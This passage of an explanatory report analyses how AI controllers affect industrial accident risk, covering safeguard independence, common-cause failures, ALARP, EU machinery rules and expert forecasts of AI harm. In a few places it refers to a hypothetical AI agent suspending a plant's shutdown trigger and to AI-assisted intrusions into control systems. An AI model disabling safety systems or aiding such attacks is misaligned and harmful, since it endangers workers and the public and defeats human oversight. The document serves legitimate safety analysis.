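The example used 0.1 and 0.01 for the two probabilities, which assumes that both safeguards are independent of the upset. Now suppose an AI controller causes the upset by misjudging a dangerous temperature as normal, and the same AI decides when to sound the alarm. The alarm doesn't sound, so the operator never responds. The probability that this safeguard fails rises from 0.1 to 1, which makes the accident rate ten times higher.

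The remaining assumption is that the safety system is independent of the AI. That assumption also fails if an AI agent can suspend a shutdown trigger, as the hypothetical agent in the previous section can.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| The AI also supplies the alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 years |
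| The AI has also disabled the safety system in 10% of upsets | 0.1 × 1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) | About 1 in 92 years |
| The AI has also disabled the safety system in every upset | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 1 in 10 years |

In the last row, every upset becomes an explosion. Even when such common-cause failures are rare, they can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose the safeguards fail independently in 99% of upsets, but a shared cause disables both in the other 1%. The accident rate is then 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about one in 900 years, which is eleven times the original estimate. Making the safety system ten times as reliable would lower that rate by only 8%, because most of the remaining accidents would come from the shared cause.

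Layer-of-protection analysis has rules against this mistake. The fuel-storage guidance requires each layer to be effective, independent and testable, and gives no credit to an alarm that relies on the component that caused the upset. Teaching slides from Purdue University add that an engineer should count the operator only once, and only if there are about 20 minutes to respond. A careful engineer who knew that the AI supplied the alarm would therefore calculate one accident in 1,000 years from the start. But shared software is harder to spot than a shared gauge, because a controller and an alarm that look separate on a diagram may use the same trained model, or two models trained on the same faulty data.

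Companies have not always followed the rules even with simple equipment. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel depots had submitted to the British regulator after Buncefield. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. The companies usually assumed that an alarm or an operator would fail one time in 10, a figure copied from the standard without evidence from the site. Their estimates of the chance that spilled fuel would ignite ranged from 3% to 90%. Only one of the 15 analyses included a test of how much its conclusion depended on a doubtful input.

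The reviewers accepted what the documents said and did not visit the sites, and practice may have improved since 2009. They also noted that the consultants who wrote most of the analyses generally recommended better protection anyway, so a poor estimate can still lead to a good decision. A plant with a learned controller would be harder to analyse than these depots, which had only gauges, valves and people.

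### One model in a thousand plants

If 1,000 plants each average one accident per 10,000 years, the whole group averages 0.1 accidents a year. This average is the same whether the plants fail separately or together, because expected numbers add up even when events are linked, but the pattern of accidents can be very different.

| How the plants fail | Chance of any accident in a year | Accidents when it happens | Average per year |
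|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 10% | Almost always 1 | 0.1 |
| In groups of 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| All together | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The hypothetical explosion used earlier to compare severity scales killed 12 people and caused $400 million of damage. A thousand such explosions at once would kill 12,000 people and cause $400 billion of damage, both beyond the moderate range. Hospitals that could treat 30 injured people from one plant might be unable to treat those from several, and companies would compete for the same repair crews and spare parts.

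Linked failures are also harder to learn from. Over ten years, the independent plants would have a 63% chance of at least one accident, which would serve as a warning for the other 999. If the plants could only fail together, there would be a 99.9% chance of no accident in those ten years, and the eventual disaster would come without warning. Ten years without an accident at 1,000 independent plants would provide 10,000 plant-years of evidence, and the rule of three would put the accident rate below 3 in 10,000 per plant per year. If the plants always failed together, the same record would provide only ten years of evidence, and the bound would be 3 in 10 per year.

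A faulty software update can quickly make separate organisations fail together. On 19 July 2024, an update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran hospitals, banks and airports. The crashes happened within 78 minutes, according to Neowin. A spare computer did not help if it had received the same update.

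Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, also told Reuters that the worldwide cost could reach $15 billion, as Semafor reported. These estimates are rough. Parametrix estimated an average loss of just under $150 million for each airline on the list, while the head of Delta Air Lines said the outage had cost his company $500 million (Fortune, 2024). Delta had an incentive to give a high figure because it was preparing to seek compensation.

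AI did not cause the outage, and most of the damage was economic, but the shared update is still a close parallel to a shared plant model. A crash may be one of the safer ways for such a model to fail, because a plant can often detect that its controller has stopped and then shut down. Plausible but wrong commands from a model that keeps running may go unnoticed.

CrowdStrike promised to release future updates in stages. If ten plants received a new model a month before the other 990, a fault that appeared immediately would damage at most those ten. Staged release would not catch a fault that appeared only in the first severe winter. Real plants use different equipment and raw materials, so a shared model would rarely endanger them all on the same day, but an attacker who found a fault in the model could do so deliberately.

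### How much risk is tolerable?

With independent safeguards, the expected loss from one plant is 0.0001 × 12, or 0.0012 deaths a year, and 0.0001 × $400 million, or $40,000 of damage a year. Valuing each death at about $13 million, the US value of a statistical life, adds $15,600 a year. The total is about $56,000 a year, excluding injuries. If the AI supplies the alarm, the total rises to about $560,000 a year.

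British law requires companies to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, a company must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A company may therefore have to spend more on a precaution than the expected loss it would prevent.

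Giving the alarm its own sensor and software would save about $500,000 a year in expected loss, so a company would clearly have to do it if it cost $60,000 a year. Suppose another safeguard, also costing $60,000 a year, would then cut the remaining risk tenfold, saving about $50,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but under ALARP the company would probably still have to install it, because $60,000 is not grossly more than $50,000. The company could refuse a safeguard that cost $5 million a year for the same benefit. No fixed ratio separates the two cases, so courts and regulators have to use judgement.

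The fuel-storage guidance also sets bands for how often a particular accident may happen. For an accident that would kill between 11 and 50 people, a rate between once in 10,000 years and once in 10 million years is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. A lower rate is "broadly acceptable". The example plant, with an accident that kills 12 people once in 10,000 years, is at the top of the tolerable band. With an AI-supplied alarm, its rate would be ten times the band's upper limit.

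Engineers use an *F–N curve* to describe the risk at a site that could have both small and large accidents, because a single accident rate doesn't distinguish between them. The curve shows how often (F) accidents kill N or more people, usually with both axes logarithmic. It never rises as N grows, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

If the 1,000 plants failed independently, their curve would stay at about 0.1 accidents a year up to N = 12 and then fall to zero, counting each explosion as a separate accident. If they all failed together, it would stay at 0.0001 a year up to N = 12,000. The expected deaths per year are the sum of F over every value of N, which is 12 × 0.1 in the first case and 12,000 × 0.0001 in the second. Both equal 1.2, so expected loss alone doesn't show which curve applies.

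HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets one limit for very large accidents. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The linked plants would meet this limit because their accident, which would kill 12,000 people, is expected only once in 10,000 years. The limit is a single point on the graph, and analysts often extend it with a line that makes the permitted frequency ten times lower for every tenfold increase in deaths. That line would allow an accident with 12,000 deaths about once in 1.2 million years, and the linked plants' frequency is 120 times higher.

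The criterion also applies to one industrial activity at a time, such as all the chemical units a company runs at one location. Each of the 1,000 plants could therefore pass its own assessment without anyone assessing the model they share. The model's supplier would be best placed to assess it, since the supplier knows where the model is in use, but the criterion was written for companies that run industrial sites.

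### Why learned components fit these methods badly

A company can estimate how often a valve will fail because thousands of similar valves have worked in similar conditions, and their failures follow a fairly steady pattern. A learned controller has no comparable failure rate, because it fails when the plant enters a state that the model handles badly, which depends on the plant as much as on the software. In the earlier example of thermal runaway, a cheaper raw material made the controller dangerous without any change to its code.

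Updating a learned controller weakens the evidence from its past operation, as it does for self-driving cars. Even without updates, by the rule of three, a company would need about 30 years without a dangerous failure to show that one controller fails less than 0.1 times a year. The learned controller at ENEOS's plant in Japan had run for about four years. The fuel-storage guidance warns that an ordinary control system may fail more often than the standard's limit of about 0.09 times a year, so 0.09 is not a safe default for a learned controller.

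Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, write that engineers can't easily divide a modern AI system into parts with their own failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and that an AI system may fail in ways missing from the engineers' diagrams. They compare assessing its risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This comparison fits an agent that plans and uses software tools better than it fits a controller that adjusts two valves.

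Conventional software already has some of these problems, since it doesn't wear out and a one-line change can invalidate past evidence. Aviation rules can require a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody could confirm that by testing, because it would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers rely instead on strict design methods, code reviews and independent backups. Reviewing the code is much less useful for a learned model, because its behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training.

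One practical answer is to assume that the AI is very unreliable. An engineer could suppose that the learned controller causes a dangerous upset every year, ten times as often as in the example. An independent alarm and a safety system that fails one time in 1,000 would together bring the accident rate back to one in 10,000 years. This approach requires only an upper limit that the AI's failure rate is unlikely to exceed, rather than an accurate estimate of that rate. It still depends on keeping the AI separate from the alarm and the safety system.

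### Standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as one that stops a robot when someone opens its cage. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 made the functional-safety requirements for industrial robots more explicit. A manufacturer can meet such requirements with conventional hardware even if a learned model controls the robot's movements, as long as the model can't override the stop.

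ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI components by whether engineers can assess them with existing functional-safety methods, need additional methods, or have no adequate method. A technical report gives advice rather than requirements, so a company can't certify a product against it. The two bodies have been working on a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

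The EU Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess six categories of higher-risk product, according to a European Parliament summary. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Machines with such systems built in are also covered, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a summary by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

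Read narrowly, "self-evolving" covers only models that keep learning after the sale, so a manufacturer could avoid the compulsory check by freezing the model. Intertek (2025) argues for a broader reading that also covers frozen models, because training has already made them hard to predict. Intertek is a certification company and would gain business from the broader reading. But its argument has some merit, since a frozen model can still misjudge a scene that its training did not cover.

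Either reading leaves out a controller that has no safety function. In the worked example, the AI that causes the upset might need no independent assessment if it only raises output, even though its errors determine how often the safety system has to act. If it also supplied the alarm, it could count as a safety component. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design in "protection against corruption", so that tampering does not make a machine dangerous. Technical standards still have to specify much of the detail.

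### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is the wider discipline that uses fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk of a whole system. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. Wisakanto and colleagues are concerned with harm to society as a whole rather than at a particular plant, and they adapt the method to general-purpose AI with three main changes.

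Assessors search for hazards by examining what the AI system can do, what it knows and what it can access, rather than starting from a list of well-known dangers. For the hypothetical agent that suspended a shutdown trigger, they would note that it can plan, knows how the shutdown system works, and has permission to schedule sensor tests. None of these is alarming alone, but by considering them together, assessors could identify the possible accident.

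They then trace the path between these features and the possible harm in both directions, much as an engineer might use an event tree and a fault tree together. The path can extend beyond the plant, for instance to hospitals that depend on its products.

Finally, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a "report card". The record of assumptions may be more useful than the final figure, because a later reader can check, for example, whether someone assumed an alarm was independent. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that tests of an AI system show only the minimum it can do, so a test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence that the system has none.

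When an accident requires several failures, estimating each one in broad bands makes the accident rate very uncertain. Suppose engineers know each of the three numbers in the worked example only to within a factor of ten: the upset rate is between 0.03 and 0.3 a year, the alarm response fails between 3% and 30% of the time, and the safety system fails between 0.3% and 3% of the time. The accident rate could be anywhere from about one in 370 years to one in 370,000. But some decisions would be the same anywhere in that range. Giving the alarm its own sensor and software, instead of leaving it to the AI that causes the upset, would cut the accident rate by a factor of between 3 and 33, whatever the other two numbers were.

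## How do experts estimate AI harms that have not happened?

When an accident has no precedent, researchers often have to ask specialists how likely it is. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of collecting such judgements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Nuclear engineers can draw on past pump failures to estimate how often a pump will fail, but AI specialists have no past cases of a frontier model wrecking a chemical plant. Estimates for AI therefore depend more on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

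### A panel of 272 specialists

MIT FutureTech's survey, which used the five-level severity scale, is one example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how 272 specialists from 37 countries judged 24 types of AI risk. The survey used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

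For each risk, specialists divided 100 points among the five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. Someone who expected a few dozen deaths but thought much worse was possible might put 70 points on level 3, 20 on level 4 and 10 on level 5. They did this for a *business as usual* scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI, and a *pragmatic mitigations* scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts. Specialists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

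The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths on the scale's physical measure, or at least $100 billion of losses on its financial measure.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
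| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm because they can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or attack computers. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates for five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

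The 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval doesn't measure the specialists' accuracy, because a thousand specialists who shared a mistaken belief would produce a very narrow interval.

### Expectations for unreliable systems

The category closest to an industrial accident is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI systems that fail to work reliably as conditions vary. The learned controller in the thermal runaway example would belong in this category. About 127 panellists listed it among their areas of expertise.

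One specialist thought level 3 harm was the most likely outcome, caused by operational failures and poor decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance. The same specialist expected worse harm if organisations relied too heavily on under-tested systems, and thought a catastrophe was possible if critical infrastructure depended on fragile AI components with no fallback. Another warned that developers in a hurry may ignore rare conditions. Both specialists' comments fit what engineers know about plant control, although neither described a factory accident.

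The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk. Manufacturing was grouped with farming, mining and construction, and this combined sector was among the less vulnerable, typically rated 2 to 3 out of 5. Saeri and colleagues link the low ratings to how little AI these industries use, so the ratings could rise as more factories install controllers trained with machine learning. Because the ratings also cover farms and building sites, they are weak evidence about chemical plants.

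The catastrophic percentages attracted the most attention, but much of the panel's probability was on smaller harms. The average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 out of 5. Removing the 21.5% of points at level 5 leaves an average of

(3.49 − 5 × 0.215) ÷ 0.785 ≈ 3.1

Excluding the catastrophic cases, the panel's expectations for this risk therefore centred on level 3 (1 to 99 casualties), well inside the moderate range. The calculation is rough because it treats the steps between levels as equal, and some of the points were probably for non-physical harms.

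The points also can't show how many accidents to expect. One specialist might foresee a single explosion that kills 12 people by 2030, and another might foresee five such explosions. Both could put all their points on level 3, yet the second expects five times as many deaths. Calculating an expected loss would require the number of accidents as well as their severity.

### Adding up the risks

It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one figure. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be

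1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The risks overlap, so this 85% is not a finding of the study. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If every catastrophe on the list happened only when the most likely one did, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. If the catastrophes rarely happened together, it could approach 100%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel about the total chance, and they warn against inferring a high one from the separate figures.

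The separate figures also come from different groups of people. Mostly different people rated environmental harm and cyberattacks, so there may be no single specialist who holds the combination of beliefs that the averages suggest.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The panel's figures also cover harms to privacy, civil rights and democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, as Mylius does, that different types of harm may not be equally bad at the same level. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, a level 5 harm, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 21.5% chance of catastrophe therefore can't be read as the chance of a million deaths.

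The money threshold is easier to reach. The original scale classed financial losses as catastrophic from $10 billion, but some AI risks already cause more than that in a year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They deliberately left a gap in the scale between the two figures.

Even with the higher threshold, harms that build up over time are hard to classify. The survey, in the wording published by MIT FutureTech, asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over five years. One specialist thought that AI discrimination would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion in five years. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on whether a respondent adds up the yearly losses or looks for a single event.

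Panellists also disagreed about what counts as harm from AI. One cited AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine as an already severe harm. Another attributed deaths in Boeing aircraft crashes to AI that nobody could interpret, although the software on the 737 MAX followed fixed rules.

Estimates of harm also depend on what would have happened without AI. One panellist gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The formula causes many deaths compared with a perfect test, but perhaps few compared with an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. Vasco Grilo raised a similar question about the whole survey in a comment on Slattery's (2026) *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by one of the researchers. He asked whether AI had increased these risks or had only become associated with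 them because people now use it almost everywhere.

Suppose a plant run by people would explode once in 5,000 years, and the same plant with a learned controller would explode once in 10,000 years. Experts who count every explosion at the automated plant as harm from AI could conclude that AI made the plant more dangerous, even though it halved the risk.

### Who was on the panel

The specialists knew about AI risk but had no proven forecasting records. Saeri and colleagues chose them because the 24 categories require technical knowledge, and they accept that forecasters might have given estimates that better match how often events happen. The researchers invited 826 specialists, directly or through other participants, and 163 completed the survey. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

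The researchers write that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But in the headline of the project's results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which makes a belief sound like a measurement. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

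Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Spread evenly, that is about 2.1% a year, roughly a hundred times the British limit of one in 5,000 a year for an industrial accident that kills 50 people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a company that applies the British limit usually calculates its accident rate from equipment records and has to show its reasoning, while the panel's 10% is an expert judgement that also covers losses of money and rights.

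Saeri and colleagues compared their results with forecasts on public prediction sites and found them consistent to within a factor of ten. One of these forecasts was a Metaculus question on whether AI would cause a thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support, because a thousand deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. The question is closer to moderate-scale harm than most AI forecasts are, and people could still score it if the harm occurred, unlike a forecast of extinction.

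### The 2022 forecasting tournament

An earlier exercise tested whether discussion could bring specialists and skilled forecasters closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, with 169 participants, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events.

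The tournament set much higher thresholds than the Delphi study. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives the typical forecasts for all causes combined. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the figures for AI alone in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

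| Median forecast for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | About 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | About 8 |

The two groups disagreed more about outcomes that were further from anything in the historical record. If that pattern holds for smaller harms, they might largely agree about the risk of a factory explosion. The tournament can't confirm this, because its catastrophe threshold was already far above the moderate range.

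Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, gives its writer's earlier estimate as 33%.

The organisers paid participants to persuade each other, but "few minds were changed", according to the tournament report. In 2023 the institute tried again with eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were worried about it. Many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. More discussion of AI itself might therefore not have helped much.

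The tournament's estimates for 2030 were far lower than the Delphi panel's. Saeri and colleagues put them at 0.01% to 0.35%, compared with the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Most of the gap could come from the thresholds, since the tournament used 800 million deaths and the Delphi study used one million and also counted financial losses. The participants and dates also differed. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants were predicting the effects of systems that few of them had used.

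### Breaking a harm into steps

Asking for one probability of disaster hides the reasoning behind the answer. A *scenario-based risk model* instead divides a harm into steps and asks specialists about each one, much as a fault tree divides an accident into component failures. The organisation SaferAI has built models of this kind for cyberattacks. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out six stages:

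1. Choose which attacks to study.
2. Divide each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. Estimate the probability of each step with little or no help from AI, from past cases and threat reports.
4. Choose indicators of how much an AI system could help.
5. Estimate how far that help would change each step.
6. Combine the results in a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws thousands of random values from the range for each step and multiplies them.

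Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the effect of AI for one of the attacks. For the others, SaferAI experimented with using language models instead, and one specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The following figures are invented, but they show how such a model works for attacks on factories.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 100 | 200 |
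| Attacker enters the office network | 20% | 40% |
| Attacker then reaches the control system | 10% | 20% |
| Attacker then damages equipment | 5% | 10% |
| Damaging attacks per year | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss at $50 million each | $5 million a year | $80 million a year |

AI doubles each of the four numbers, so the expected loss rises by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If AI helped with only the first two steps, the loss would rise fourfold. This difference matters in real attacks, such as the one on the Monterrey water utility, where the intruder had Claude's help but apparently never reached the control systems.

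A model like this can show where a safeguard would be most useful. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* gives the example of navigating a large codebase after a break-in, which attackers might rarely manage without a language model. If specialists found such a bottleneck, developers could test new AI models for that one skill.

The same multiplication makes errors grow. Suppose each of the four numbers is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. The typical error in the result is then

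2^√4 = 4

If the same specialists overestimate every step, nothing cancels, and the error is

2⁴ = 16

Unless its designers account for the possibility that the errors are linked, the simulation will draw each value separately, and its range will be too narrow if they are. Linked errors are plausible when one small panel estimates every step, and more so when one language model does.

Uncertainty about the steps can also make an average misleading, as Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay about AI that escapes human control. Suppose an accident requires three steps, and specialists think the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The average for each step is 25.5%, so the average risk of an accident is 0.255³, or about 1.7%. But the risk is 0.25% or less in seven of the eight possible combinations, and 12.5% in the one where all three probabilities are 50%.

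Bates concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below the figures people usually quote. That may be right, but a company that wants to minimise its expected loss should still use the 1.7%. The spread matters more to a company that could pay for better information, since it might learn whether it faces the 12.5% case before spending on safeguards.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attackers adapt to new defences, so a risk model built on past attacks can quickly become obsolete. This is a greater problem for sabotage than for accidents, because a faulty controller doesn't adapt to defences.

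### The case against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to justify government policy. In their view, a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways, and none of them works for extinction.

Forecasters can extrapolate from similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents among drivers in the same city. To do this, they must choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases on which they base the estimate, and that choice always involves judgement. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class is close enough to extinction by AI to be useful. Forecasters can learn nothing from the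 extinctions of other species, for example, about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it.

Past deaths from AI are little help in estimating future harm because there are too few of them to show a reliable trend, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend drawn from them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for today's AI systems.

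Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it would do, and astronomers have seen enough small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. No comparable theory covers AI, whose effects depend on future inventions and on what governments do about them.

The remaining option is personal judgement, backed by a record of good predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is weak evidence that someone can forecast very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the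 other forecaster would score better.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects one score and not the other. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out. On the same assumptions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough, or about 1,100 if every event had a true probability below 1%. This matters a good deal for forecasts of rare accidents at thousands of separate factories, but it doesn't help with forecasts of extinction, which can happen only once.

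Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also set an unlimited penalty for giving a zero probability to something that then happens. This gives an unsure forecaster good reason to choose the higher end of the range.

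Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such forecasts is partly political. A government that restricts AI, for instance by limiting the release of openly downloadable models, burdens particular people and owes them a better explanation than "a forecaster felt that the risk was 10%". Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts as research, or to private companies using them.

### Decisions without a stated probability

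The main reply is that refusing to state a probability doesn't avoid using one. The hypothetical chemical plant explosion would cost about $556 million, with its 12 deaths counted at the official US value. Suppose a safeguard costs $60,000 a year. Managers who compare costs and benefits, and decide not to buy it, are acting as if it would reduce the yearly chance of an explosion by less than

$60,000 ÷ $556 million ≈ 1 in 9,300

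They may never have thought about that number, but their decision makes sense only if they believe something like it. A government's decision not to regulate also depends on an implicit estimate of the risk. If the risk is too uncertain to justify a restriction, it is also too uncertain for anyone to be confident that the restriction is unnecessary.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) responds directly to Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing more broadly for putting numbers on rare events. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform with an obvious interest in promoting such estimates. A forum summary of the paper adds that numerical forecasts show over time who predicts AI progress well, and that they can supplement scenario planning without replacing it. A forecast of "a 5% chance by 2030" is easier to check than "a serious possibility".

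These replies show that probabilities are hard to avoid, but not that any particular estimate is accurate. A decision also needs less precision than a forecast appears to offer. The plant's managers need to know only whether the reduction in risk is above or below one in 9,300, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten may still fall on the correct side of that threshold. For questions that can't be answered even that precisely, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends ways of expressing uncertainty without a probability. P(doom) is an informal name for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

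### Forecasts of factory accidents

Some objections to extinction forecasts apply more strongly than others to moderate-scale harm. The reference-class problem is much smaller for a chemical plant, since engineers have decades of records on valves, alarms, operators and explosions. However, they lack a failure rate for the learned controller. They might borrow one from conventional control systems, the few learned controllers already in use or self-driving cars. Each choice would give a different rate, but the failure rate is only one of several inputs to the estimate.

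Forecasters can also check their estimates against what happens. If someone claims that a type of controller has a 1% chance of causing an explosion at a plant each year, a year without an explosion at 300 independent plants would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower, by the rule of three. The evidence would be much weaker if the plants all ran the same model. Anyone scoring the forecast would need investigators to have recorded whether a learned controller was in use.

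Changing technology is as serious a problem for forecasts of harm in factories as it is for forecasts of extinction. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. A panel that met today might give different answers about cyberattacks, and a forecast for 2030 has to allow for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Forecasting is a little easier for factories because plants change more slowly than software, but a company can install a new AI model in an old plant overnight.

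Vague outcomes are the easiest fault to correct. A survey could ask in how many chemical plant accidents between 2027 and 2030 at least ten people will die and investigators will name a learned controller as a contributing cause. Specialists could answer with a number instead of spreading points over five levels, and within a few years anyone could compare their answers with the accident record.

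Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a panel warns of explosions and companies respond by fitting independent alarms, the explosions may not happen, and the panel will look wrong because people acted on its warning. The Delphi study used two scenarios to try to deal with this, but only one future will happen, so nobody can score the forecasts for the other. The study's description of "pragmatic mitigations" was also short, so specialists may have imagined quite different policies.

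Researchers could compare the actual accident rates of factories with and without independent alarms, because some plants will fit them years before others do. They would have to allow for the possibility that careful companies fit the alarms first and would have had fewer accidents anyway.

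## Do small accidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that some safety managers still rely on. He concluded that, out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. On this view, a company can prevent serious accidents by preventing small ones. If the ratio held for AI, analysts could use counts of minor injuries and near misses to estimate the likelihood of a serious accident, such as a wrecked factory.

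Nobody can check the figures, because Heinrich's original data are not available. According to Safety+Health, the safety writer Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. A case-by-case review published by the American Society of Safety Professionals found no constant ratio, and found that only some minor incidents could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone.

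There is better support for the looser claim that workplaces with more small accidents are more likely to have a serious one. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 US mining sites between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Mines with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death. More severe incidents were generally stronger predictors, although this pattern depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity. They tested only whether a death occurred, so the study is weak evidence about disasters that kill dozens of people.

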